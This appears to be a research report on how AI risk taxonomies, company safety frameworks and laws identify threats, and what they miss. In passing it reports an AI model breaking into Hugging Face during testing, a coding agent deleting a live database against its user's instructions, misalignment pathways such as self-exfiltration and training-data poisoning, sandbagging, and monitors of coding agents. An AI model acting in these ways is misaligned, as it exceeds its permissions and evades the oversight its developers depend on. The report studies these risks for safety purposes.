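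Surveys of public opinion on AI often involve a diverse group only in rating statements, not in writing them. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public rated the same statements about what AI might do within ten years, including that it "destroys humanity". The ratings show where the two groups disagree, and people who would suffer a harm may well be better judges of how bad it is. But the researchers wrote all the statements in advance, so participants couldn't point out a missing one. Consulting the public this way may therefore help a company prioritize the threats it has already listed, but it won't reveal new ones.

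Panels may also reject an idea because of who proposed it. In *Impact of Gender on the Evaluation of Security Decisions*, Mbaka and Tuma (2023) say that little is known about how gender and education affect such judgements. They ran a randomised survey that varied the gender and seniority of the analyst proposing a security measure. Conservation panels already conceal who submitted each issue, which is an easy precaution whether or not the bias is large.

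A drawback of concealing names is that the panel can't see that the one person worried about drug interactions is a pharmacist. The organisers do know, so they can ask another pharmacist to examine the threat before the panel votes. If the second pharmacist confirms it, the threat should stay on the list even if the rest of the panel ranks it last.

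## How were current AI threat taxonomies assembled?

People who compile AI threat taxonomies often start with other people's lists. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland did this for the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in enough detail to show where a threat could have been left out.

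### Searching for lists of risks

The team first looked for documents that classify AI risks, then for the risks in those documents. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. They searched for English-language documents that contained a term for AI, a word such as "taxonomy" or "review", and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed up references and citations, and asked experts which documents were missing. Altogether they found 17,288 unique records.

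Software trained on the team's screening decisions moved the most promising records to the front of the queue, so the team could stop after 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43: 21 from the database search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts.

The team designed its stopping rules to find 95% of the relevant records. One rule required the search to turn up four papers the team already knew were important. It found only three, because a software bug had put the fourth several thousand places further down the queue. When the team switched to a different model, the missing paper was one of the first two records. Anyone searching for threats could take the same precaution by choosing a few known threats in advance and checking whether the method finds them. This check would not show how well the method finds unknown threats, which are probably harder to find.

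The 95% target also applied only to the records the team had collected, which didn't include some existing frameworks. Eight of the 31 documents added later date from 2023 or earlier, so they were already available when the team searched. One of them, the UK government's discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, entered the repository in December 2025 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Update*, 2025). The first version therefore had at most 43 of 51 eligible documents, or about 84%. That is respectable recall for a literature search, but it doesn't measure how many threats the missing documents would have added.

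The eligibility rules probably matter more for novel threats. The team kept only broad frameworks. They left out documents about a single country, industry, AI tool or kind of risk, as well as book chapters, theses, commentaries and anything not in English. They added the rule against documents on a single kind of risk after registering their plan, to keep only the most relevant material. The rules kept the project manageable, but a new threat is likely to appear first in a specialised paper, and the review would normally miss it until a broader framework included it.

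### Fitting the risks into an existing scheme

Five researchers copied each risk from the documents, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The team then used best-fit framework synthesis, which meant choosing an existing scheme, sorting the risks into its categories, and changing the scheme only where risks did not fit.

The AI Risk Repository started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, because it was comprehensive and often cited. One researcher sorted 100 risks into its categories, and the team revised the categories. They revised them again after another 100, and the researcher then sorted the remaining 577. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or weak governance among the people developing them. A third revision produced seven domains, such as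 "misinformation", divided into 23 subdomains.

The method can correct omissions in the scheme it starts from. DeepMind's taxonomy had no area for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. This area is now the largest domain in the repository. It contains 26% of the entries, and 78% of the documents mention some part of it. But the team stopped revising the scheme once it could accommodate all the relevant risks in the database, so a threat missing from the database could not have changed it.

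Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that starting from an existing scheme imposes a particular "lens". They also say that having two people extract and code each document would have reduced errors, and that nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way. The team could not place 219 of the 1,725 entries now in the database, mostly because they were too vague or did not describe a risk. An auditor looking for missing categories might start with those 219 entries.

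The team updates the repository by asking framework authors, other experts and the public for documents it has missed. It accepted 22 of the 44 suggestions it received between May 2024 and March 2025, and nine of the 78 it received in the rest of 2025. The falling acceptance rate could mean that few broad frameworks are still missing. It is weaker evidence that few threats are missing, because a new threat can enter the database by this route only after it appears in a published framework.

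### Twice as many entries and one new category

MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy reported that the first version contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks. The 2026 version has more than twice as many.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 43 | 74 |
| Risks extracted | 777 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Subdomains covered by the average framework | 34% | 35% |
| Subdomains covered by the fullest framework | 70% | 83% |

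*The 2026 average is calculated from Slattery and colleagues' coverage table, without two documents that had no risks they could classify.*

The 1,725 entries include repeats of the same threat. If 40 documents list loss of privacy, the database has at least 40 entries for it. The number of subdomains, which has risen by one, is a better guide to the variety of threats.

The average framework still covers only about eight subdomains, so newer frameworks are not noticeably broader than older ones. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many were meant to cover a narrow subject. The fullest one in 2024 was DeepMind's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, with 16 of 23 subdomains. The fullest is now by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, with 20 of 24. Even that framework omits AI that works less well for some groups of people, AI that pollutes the information people share, the devaluation of human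 work, and the welfare of AI systems. A company that used any single framework as its checklist would leave out at least four subdomains, or about 16 with an average one.

The 24 subdomains are so broad that most new threats will fit into one of them, so the list isn't shown to be nearly complete just because 31 more documents added only one subdomain. In December 2025, for example, the team added a framework on robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, and placed its risks in nine existing subdomains, including "governance failure" and "overreliance and unsafe use".

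The subdomain "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" includes fake nude pictures of a colleague, since its examples range from plagiarism and impersonation to humiliating or sexual imagery. A framework that mentions only students cheating with AI would also count as covering this subdomain. The coverage figures are therefore based on lenient matching, and strict matching would lower them.

Coding can also hide threats that a framework does contain. The team put each entry in the single most relevant subdomain, so an entry that covered both scams and political propaganda would count toward only one of them. The percentages are best read as a rough guide to what authors emphasise.

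### The category that arrived late

The new subdomain is "multi-agent risks", or harm from AI systems interacting with each other. Slattery and colleagues give an example from a report by the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Some driving models had learned American conventions for making way for an ambulance, and others had learned Indian ones. All of them had the goal of clearing a path, but when researchers put them on the same road, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, a failure that testing each model alone could miss.

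In the coverage table, none of the first 56 frameworks is marked as covering this subdomain, while five of the later ones are. A few of the first 56 may have touched on it without being marked, if nobody recoded them after the category was added. The report by Hammond and colleagues is one of only two documents in the repository that cover just one of the 24 subdomains. A strict reading of the rule against documents on a single kind of risk would have excluded it, although it distinguishes several ways in which interacting systems can fail.

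The taxonomy might also have lacked a subdomain on the welfare of AI systems if the search had missed one 2016 literature review. In 2024, that review was the only one of the 43 documents to include the topic. A second document now includes it, but its lead author, Risto Uuk, also co-authored the MIT paper, so the document may not be independent of that paper.

These cases illustrate a limit that a better literature search cannot remove. A pooled list omits any threat that every author left out, so every framework's coverage score is higher than it should be. In 2024, the MIT team warned that its database might lack emerging risks, risks specific to one field, and risks overlooked because of the researchers' own biases, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*.

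The repository could still help people look for risks it omits. Besides sorting risks into 24 subdomains, the team classified each one by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional (an expected result of pursuing a goal), and whether it occurs before or after release. They adapted this scheme from a 2016 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The most common combination, with 18% of the risks, was a person intentionally causing harm after release. Intentional harm by an AI system before release accounted for less than 2%.

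An analyst could use the sparse combinations much as a HAZOP team uses guidewords, for example by asking what an AI system pursuing a goal could do to its own developers during testing. A low count may mean that authors have neglected a kind of threat or that few such threats exist, and an analyst can only find out which by trying to think of more.

### Workshops, consultations, expert panels and incidents

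Other taxonomies started from different material, which affects what they were likely to miss. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford. It considers threats to digital, physical and political security, and illustrates them with short scenarios. Workshop participants can describe attacks that nobody has carried out or published, which a literature search can't find. But the resulting list depends on who attends. The paper also excludes accidents, because its subject is deliberate misuse.

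DeepMind's team combined workshops with a review of research in computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. The version of its taxonomy that the MIT team used marks ten risks as observed and ten as anticipated. This simple practice is useful because an auditor can later check whether the anticipated risks appeared. DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy covers two subdomains that the 2022 one did not, including AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with people's. Part of this change reflects a wider scope, since the later paper also covers more kinds of AI.

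The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consulted a public working group for its 2024 profile of generative AI risks and invited anyone to comment on a draft. Such a consultation can still miss threats to people who don't follow the work of standards agencies, and a published draft may steer commenters towards the risks already in it.

A large group of experts from many countries reviews the available research for the *International AI Safety Report*. Experts can weigh conflicting studies better than a keyword search can, but threats without published evidence are harder to include. The MIT team classified the 2024 interim report and the 2025 edition and found 11 subdomains in each, ten of them the same. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, so differences between its coverage and that of the earlier two would partly reflect that choice of scope.

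MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers, so every technique has some evidence behind it. The demonstrations allow ATLAS to include attacks that criminals have not yet used. Job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots are outside its scope because they are not attacks on AI systems.

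The MIT team's 74 documents don't include ATLAS or the 2018 report, but they do include two taxonomies built from reported incidents. These are MITRE's LILAC, which deals with public chatbots, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li and colleagues.

| Taxonomy | Main source of its threats | MIT subdomains covered (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2022 | Research literature and workshops | 13 |
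| NIST profile, 2024 | Public working group and comments on a draft | 10 |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | Experts reviewing research | 11 |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 499 reported incidents | 15 |
| MITRE's LILAC, 2024 | 135 reported chatbot incidents | 6 |

The incident-based taxonomy by Li and colleagues is the broadest of the five, even though it includes only what has already gone wrong. It has nothing under AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or multi-agent risks, either because such incidents had not happened or because nobody had reported them in a form the researchers could use. In another document in the repository, Ze Shen Chin works out step by step how AI could lead to catastrophe. It covers only five subdomains, but two of them, AI pursuing its own goals and competition between developers, are missing from the incident-based list. Together,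 the two cover 17 of the 24 subdomains, so combining lists made in different ways can be worthwhile even when one is short.

These figures can't show which way of making a list is best, because the authors had different purposes and longer documents have more room for categories. They also can't show which lists name the largest number of real threats, because a vague sentence counts as much as a worked-out threat model.

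### How many separate opinions are there?

According to the MIT team's figures, 63% of the frameworks mention discrimination and 60% mention cyberattacks or weapons. More than 40 groups produced the frameworks, but many had read each other's work, so their judgements were not fully independent.

In November 2025, Google Scholar listed 1,106 citations of DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy and 668 of the 2022 version, which ranked first and third among the repository's documents. Not all of these citations come from taxonomies, so they don't measure how often taxonomies cite one another. The MIT team found 13 of its first 43 frameworks by following references and citations from other frameworks, which is a stronger hint that taxonomies draw on one another. Several other frameworks, including reviews of the ethics of generative AI and of artificial general intelligence, summarize earlier literature.

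Some of the documents also share authors. Three are successive versions of DeepMind's taxonomy, and two are successive editions of the Safety Report. This overlap inflates the apparent support most for risks that are mentioned less often. Twelve frameworks mention AI that works less well for some groups of people, such as speakers of less common languages, but three of them are the DeepMind papers, so a quarter of the apparent support comes from one team.

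Agreement between these documents can make their coverage look complete when it isn't. DeepMind's 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 of the MIT taxonomy's 24 subdomains. The capture–recapture formula therefore estimates a total of 13 × 13 ÷ 13 = 13 subdomains, 11 fewer than the taxonomy contains.

Comparing two lists from different organisations gives a somewhat better estimate. NIST's profile covers ten subdomains and the 2025 Safety Report covers 11, with six in common, so the formula gives 10 × 11 ÷ 6, or about 18. The two lists together cover 15, which implies that about three subdomains are missing from both, but at least nine are. Some of the nine are missing partly because NIST was writing only about generative AI. The estimate is still far too low, and there is no reason to expect it to do better with threats that the MIT taxonomy also misses.

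The repository may make future lists more alike. At its launch, Slattery told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that decision-makers who consult incomplete overviews might "develop collective blind spots". A single broad reference helps with this, because a company that would have relied on a framework with eight subdomains now has 24 to consider. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 as a checklist when reviewing a product's design, but if everyone does so, they will all miss the risks it omits.

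The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that one organisation has already built a framework of safeguards on its repository and another has included its taxonomies in a set of governance tools. The initiative's incident tracker sorts real events into the same categories. Such reuse saves effort and makes lists easier to compare, but agreement between two lists derived from the repository is not evidence that either is complete. An incident that fits none of the repository's 24 subdomains could also end up in the nearest one, where nobody would notice that it was new.

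Compilers could reduce the problem by recording which earlier taxonomies they read and when. An auditor could then group related documents and count each group once.

### Ranking 24 risks that were already on the list

The MIT and Queensland researchers have also used the taxonomy to find out which risks experts consider most serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts rated the 24 subdomains in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

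For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. These were the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming that nobody takes extra precautions:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
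|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If companies and governments took practical and affordable precautions, five would still be above 10% and all 24 above 5%. The order within the top five means little, since the severity scores are almost equal.

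The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The answer format could also have raised the estimates for unlikely catastrophes. Research on partition priming suggests that unsure people tend to drift towards equal shares, which would be 20% for each of the five levels of harm. This drift need not change which risks rank highest.

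The study also shows that a listed risk can still be left out of the main results. Its scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but none that an AI system could suffer, so experts struggled to rate the welfare of AI systems. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and caution against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Threats to animals would have been similarly hard to rate.

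The study could do very little to find omissions, because the first round already consisted of rating the 24 risks. Experts could point out missing risks in a comment, but the rankings cover only those in the taxonomy. The lead authors on at least five frameworks in the repository, including Gipiškis and Chin, are among the study's co-authors, as are many of the panellists. Some of the experts may therefore have been rating categories that their own work helped create.

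The conservation scan for 2026 also used anonymous scoring over several rounds, but its organisers asked for new issues first.

| | MIT repository | MIT expert ranking | Conservation scan for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Published frameworks | The repository's 24 subdomains | Panel members and people they asked |
| Who took part | Ten authors, and people who suggested documents | 272 AI experts | 26 panel members, who reached about 700 people |
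| Fixed prompts for thinking of threats | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Private scoring | No | Three rounds | Two rounds |
| Search for unlisted threats | Requests for missing frameworks | List fixed in advance | Requests for little-known issues |
| Revision | Reviews twice a year | Ratings could change between rounds | New list every year |
| Check against later events | Undocumented | Not yet possible, as the forecasts run to 2030 | Ten-year review of the first scan |

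A future MIT survey could add the missing step with little extra work. Before showing the experts the 24 risks, the researchers could ask each expert to describe in a few sentences three ways AI might cause serious harm. They could then match the answers strictly against the database and have specialists examine any that matched nothing. Even if only one expert in 50 described a plausible threat that no framework contains, a panel of 272 would produce five or six such threats.

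## How do AI companies and regulators search for risks not yet on their lists?

AI companies keep their own, much shorter lists of threats. These lists have more direct consequences than a public taxonomy because companies use them to decide what to test before releasing a model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, many leading developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which usually contain these lists. A typical framework sets a threshold for each risk it names, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards the company needs once a model reaches that threshold. A threat that the framework doesn't name has no threshold, so no test result can trigger safeguards against it.

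### What twelve companies promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The researchers work at SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it never mentioned the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledged it and 100% if its practice was exemplary. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

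Nine of the 12 companies tracked two to four kinds of risk, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Every company scored 10% or less on having a process to find new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal some, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a search. The companies also scored 10% or less on using red-team findings to update their threat models, and the framework would not require anyone to add a new threat that a red team found.

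A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This would hardly help it find unknown risks, though, because no company has a good process for doing so.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers. A company could also earn a high score by promising a search and then doing it badly. The researchers were not entirely independent. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, led the work the criteria come from. These ties could affect the ranking, but they are unlikely to explain the result on new risks, where G42 did as badly as everyone else.

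### What had changed by late 2026

AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists identifying unknown risks among the processes that OpenAI's first framework set up in December 2023. The low score for the April 2025 version suggests that OpenAI later dropped or weakened this commitment.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework says the company has "structured processes" for identifying risks, which draw on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. It doesn't give the steps that staff follow, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone looks systematically for unfamiliar threats.

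*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then decided to rewrite the older framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the highest threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify that model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, and said that a framework to codify this was in progress.

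The guidelines include investigating cases of model misbehavior, which could reveal new threats after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containment during research, close monitoring during internal use and further protections after release. Such safeguards can stop some unlisted threats, because a sealed test environment doesn't depend on knowing what the model will try, but they don't add new threats to the list.

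Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one AI that automates research. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that gives its criteria for deciding which threat models to assess. This is an improvement, because outsiders can dispute a criterion more easily than an unexplained list. However, the requirement does not commit the company to search for new threats, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports rely largely on what the company says about itself.

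Outside reviewers might point out a threat missing from a company's list. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request an external review since April, according to the company's record of changes. It did not request one for the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### How a threat gets onto a company's list

OpenAI and Meta were the two companies that Stelling and colleagues singled out for publishing criteria for including a risk. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Neither company explained why the risks it left out had failed. The criteria can exclude a good deal:

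| Criterion | What it asks | A threat it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can anyone describe how the harm would come about? | One whose mechanism nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Can the company test for the capability behind it? | One that appears only when many AI systems interact |
| Severe | Would the harm be very large? | Harassment of one person at a time |
| Net new | Was it out of reach without advanced AI? | Fake nude pictures, which people already made with editing software |
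| Instantaneous or irremediable | Is it too sudden or too lasting to put right? | A slow loss of trust in doctors |

*The examples are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.*

Measurability is the hardest test for novel threats to pass. For example, staff might suspect that thousands of AI agents trading with one another could crash a market. The harm is plausible and severe, but each agent behaves well when tested alone and nobody knows how to test thousands together, so the threat gets no threshold. Without one, nobody has much reason to fund research into a test, and the threat may still be unmeasurable at the next review.

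The Canadian company Cohere openly used similar reasoning to leave out AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons. Stelling and colleagues quote its description of studies of these risks as often "lacking clear theoretical threat models or developed empirical methods". That may be a fair description of the research, but it shows how little is known about the threats, not that they are unlikely.

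How easy a risk is to measure also affects how companies treat those already on their lists. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". A better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats. But a model that was unusually good at designing weapons and mediocre at AI research might go unnoticed.

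Companies have a reasonable case for keeping the list short. Each entry commits a company to building tests, setting a threshold and preparing safeguards, and a test that doesn't track the danger may give false reassurance. Anthropic says it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it deals with other harms through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society. A threat missing from the framework may therefore be on another list in the same company.

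Cyberattacks, for example, have no threshold of their own in Anthropic's policy, yet a policy proposal on Anthropic's website lists them among four catastrophic risks that a law should prioritise. Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but finds the exclusion odd.

A company can keep its main list short and still track threats that fail the measurability test by putting them on a second list, with a person responsible for each threat and a date for reconsidering it. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar set of "research categories", which includes models deliberately underperforming in tests. A second list is useful only if the company funds the research that would let a threat move to the main list.

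### What the law requires

Both main laws on frontier AI name particular risks, but only the European rules also require companies to look for others. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories must also list other risks that could affect society on a large scale. They start from broad areas such as public health and fundamental rights, then decide which risks their model poses. Their evaluations must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

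California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A product that harmed thousands of users one at a time would fall outside this definition. Developers can look for threats the definition excludes, but the law doesn't require them to.

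| | Named risks | Duty to look further |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four | Yes, but the company chooses the method |
| California's SB 53 | Three kinds of incident | No |

A legal list of risks can keep a threat under consideration when a measurability test would have removed it. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, and the 2025 version dropped it. The 2026 document, written for the new laws, restored the topic as harmful manipulation, even though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document also includes nuclear weapons, although the company says it can't fully study them without classified information.

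The wider duty has had less visible effect. OpenAI's document, which is also its public summary under the Code, has exactly the four categories that the Code names. The company may have searched thoroughly and found nothing else serious enough, or it may have hardly searched. A published record of the risks it considered and rejected would help regulators tell which happened.

### Control loops and what-if questions

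Companies that want to look further could borrow methods from engineering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds only limited use of these methods in frontier AI so far. Several of the reviewers also work on AI risk lists or frameworks, and one of them, Henry Papadatos, co-wrote the SaferAI study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

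Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to find dangers in how people and machines control one another. HAZOP and FMEA mostly start from a deviation or failure, whereas STPA can also uncover accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw control loops, in which a controller commands a process and receives feedback from it, and ask how each command could be unsafe.

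In one such loop, a safety team is the controller and a model in training is the process. The team can order a halt, and its feedback consists of alerts from an automated monitor. STPA asks about four kinds of unsafe command:

| How the halt order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The model attacks an outside computer and training continues |
| Giving it causes harm | The halt erases records that would show what the model changed |
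| It comes at the wrong time | The alert takes 30 minutes and the attack takes five |
| It ends too soon | Staff restart training before finding a program the model left elsewhere |

The analysts then work backwards to find causes. In the first row, the team may give no order because it received no alert, perhaps because nobody switched the monitor on, thinking the model was too weak to need one. Constantin reports that OpenAI similarly underestimated what its model could do, and so was not monitoring it when it broke into Hugging Face. This does not show that STPA would have predicted the breach, since it is easy to draw the right loop afterwards. But the third row raises a useful question about OpenAI's new monitoring, which aims to give an alert within 30 minutes.

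In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument about an AI agent that might leak a company's data, and concluded that the method could identify causes that less structured analysis might miss. The study was a demonstration without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't measure what share of causes STPA finds. Any new causes were new routes to a harm people were already studying. STPA is unlikely to find a kind of harm that the analysts didn't think of as a loss at the start.

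Structured what-if analysis (SWIFT), which one group at the London warfarin clinic used, needs less preparation. In an invented example about an AI tutor, the prompt "timing" might lead to "What if a pupil asks for help with something other than homework at two in the morning?", and "amount" to "What if 10,000 pupils get the same wrong answer?" Ziosi and colleagues describe the technique but don't say how many AI threats it has found.

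They warn that methods built for bounded, predictable systems are hard to apply to frontier AI. A HAZOP team can ask what happens if a pipe carries less water than intended, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use to depart from. Analysing one product at a time would partly avoid this problem. It would also make a team consider what the model can access and who uses it. Ziosi and colleagues say company frameworks neglect these factors in favour of the model's capabilities.

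Other structured work starts from known risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes six commonly discussed risks along seven dimensions, such as intent and reach, and maps the steps from hazard to harm. This could reveal an overlooked step where a safeguard would help, but it is less likely to reveal a new risk because the six were fixed in advance.

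### Testing without a fixed target

In open-ended red teaming, testers explore a system without a set list of harms. In 2022 work that Stelling and colleagues mention, Anthropic's researchers collected nearly 39,000 attempts by paid volunteers to make language models behave badly. The results ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical answers. The exercise showed that open-ended testing finds real problems, but nobody could calculate how many it missed without an independent list for comparison. Most of the problems it found would also fit an existing category under lenient matching.

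Everyday use inside a company is another open-ended test. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that employees routinely report surprising behaviour by its models, and that an AI supervisor checks a sample of what its coding agents do. The supervisor detected 91% of 187 artificial attacks and raised about 10,000 flags a week. Software filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Recall figures like the 91% are rare in this field, but this one covers only attacks that somebody had already imagined. It doesn't show how often the supervisor would notice unfamiliar misbehaviour, or whether such a case would reach the researcher.

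Anthropic says it is less likely to investigate reported failures that are rare and "have no clear path to catastrophe". This is a sensible use of limited staff, but a new threat may fit this description when it first appears. Investigating a small random sample of these failures each month would give such a threat some chance of being recognised.

### Can a company show that its list is long enough?

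Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes a section arguing that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Its analysis of misalignment considers eight pathways, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself outside the company. Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable list of things that could go wrong, but disputes that "ruling these out rules out everything else too". For instance, the threat model covers deliberate harm but leaves out carelessness and honest mistakes, which can also do serious damage.

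Mowshowitz adds that the eight pathways would be better evidence if they were a "held out test set", meaning threats that nobody considered while designing the safeguards. A company could create such a set by having one team write threat models and keep some of them secret from the team designing the safeguards. If the safeguards also stopped the secret threats, the company would have some reason to expect them to work against threats that neither team had imagined. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders wrote the secret threats, because the two teams may share the same blind spots.

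Ziosi and colleagues leave the larger methodological questions open. They ask how to identify events with no precedent when incident databases mostly contain incidents that attracted public attention, and how to anticipate harms that appear only after other companies have built a model into their products. They also ask how techniques designed for simpler systems could capture unknown risks at all. They caution that a topic may have few open problems on their list because nobody has explored it enough to know what the problems are.

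Companies can already adopt one recommended practice, which is to record in their risk register the scope and assumptions behind each search, the methods used, and every later change to the list. If the register also included rejected threats, someone investigating a future incident could tell whether the company had missed the threat or dropped it because nobody could measure it.

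## Which AI harms appeared before the taxonomies named them?

Outsiders can rarely read a company's risk register, but anyone can compare the public taxonomies with the databases that collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. Researchers who have done this usually find that nearly every incident fits some category, though often very loosely.

### What the audits counted

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from May to November 2025 into nine domains, such as privacy, bias and unreliable outputs. Every incident fitted a domain, but 81 were classed as misuse, which covers any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes". None of the nine domains is about people becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or about AI that acts against its developers' wishes, though a lenient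 coder could file either under misuse or unreliable outputs. Huwyler had also used the same incident database to build the taxonomy, so the test was not fully independent.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records about AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a company's database. It matched the records to ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security problems. Thirty-six records (7%) were outside the list's scope, which is limited to software agents. The other 451 each fitted at least one entry.

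The same researchers also compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for agents. InjecAgent is designed to test for hidden instructions, so an attacker triggers the failure in every test. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent reportedly deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would not have tested for any of these 92 failures.

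Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, used a method that was more likely to reveal missing categories. Two researchers coded 499 incidents, starting from a merged list of harms from earlier taxonomies and adding to it when something did not fit. They added one harm, "overburdening ecosystems". For instance, several magazines closed their submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed the editors. The earlier taxonomies had therefore named nearly all of the 41 harms on the finished list. Part of this agreement was to be expected, because one of those taxonomies had already been tested on reported incidents.

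The earlier list of causes was much less complete. Li and colleagues began with a list of engineering failures and had to add several failures of use, including malicious use and passing off AI's work as a person's. Failures of use came up 301 times, more than the other three groups combined (239). The older list was only meant to cover engineering. Even so, the earlier work had named almost every kind of harm but left out many of the ways people cause them, and strict matching depends on those causes.

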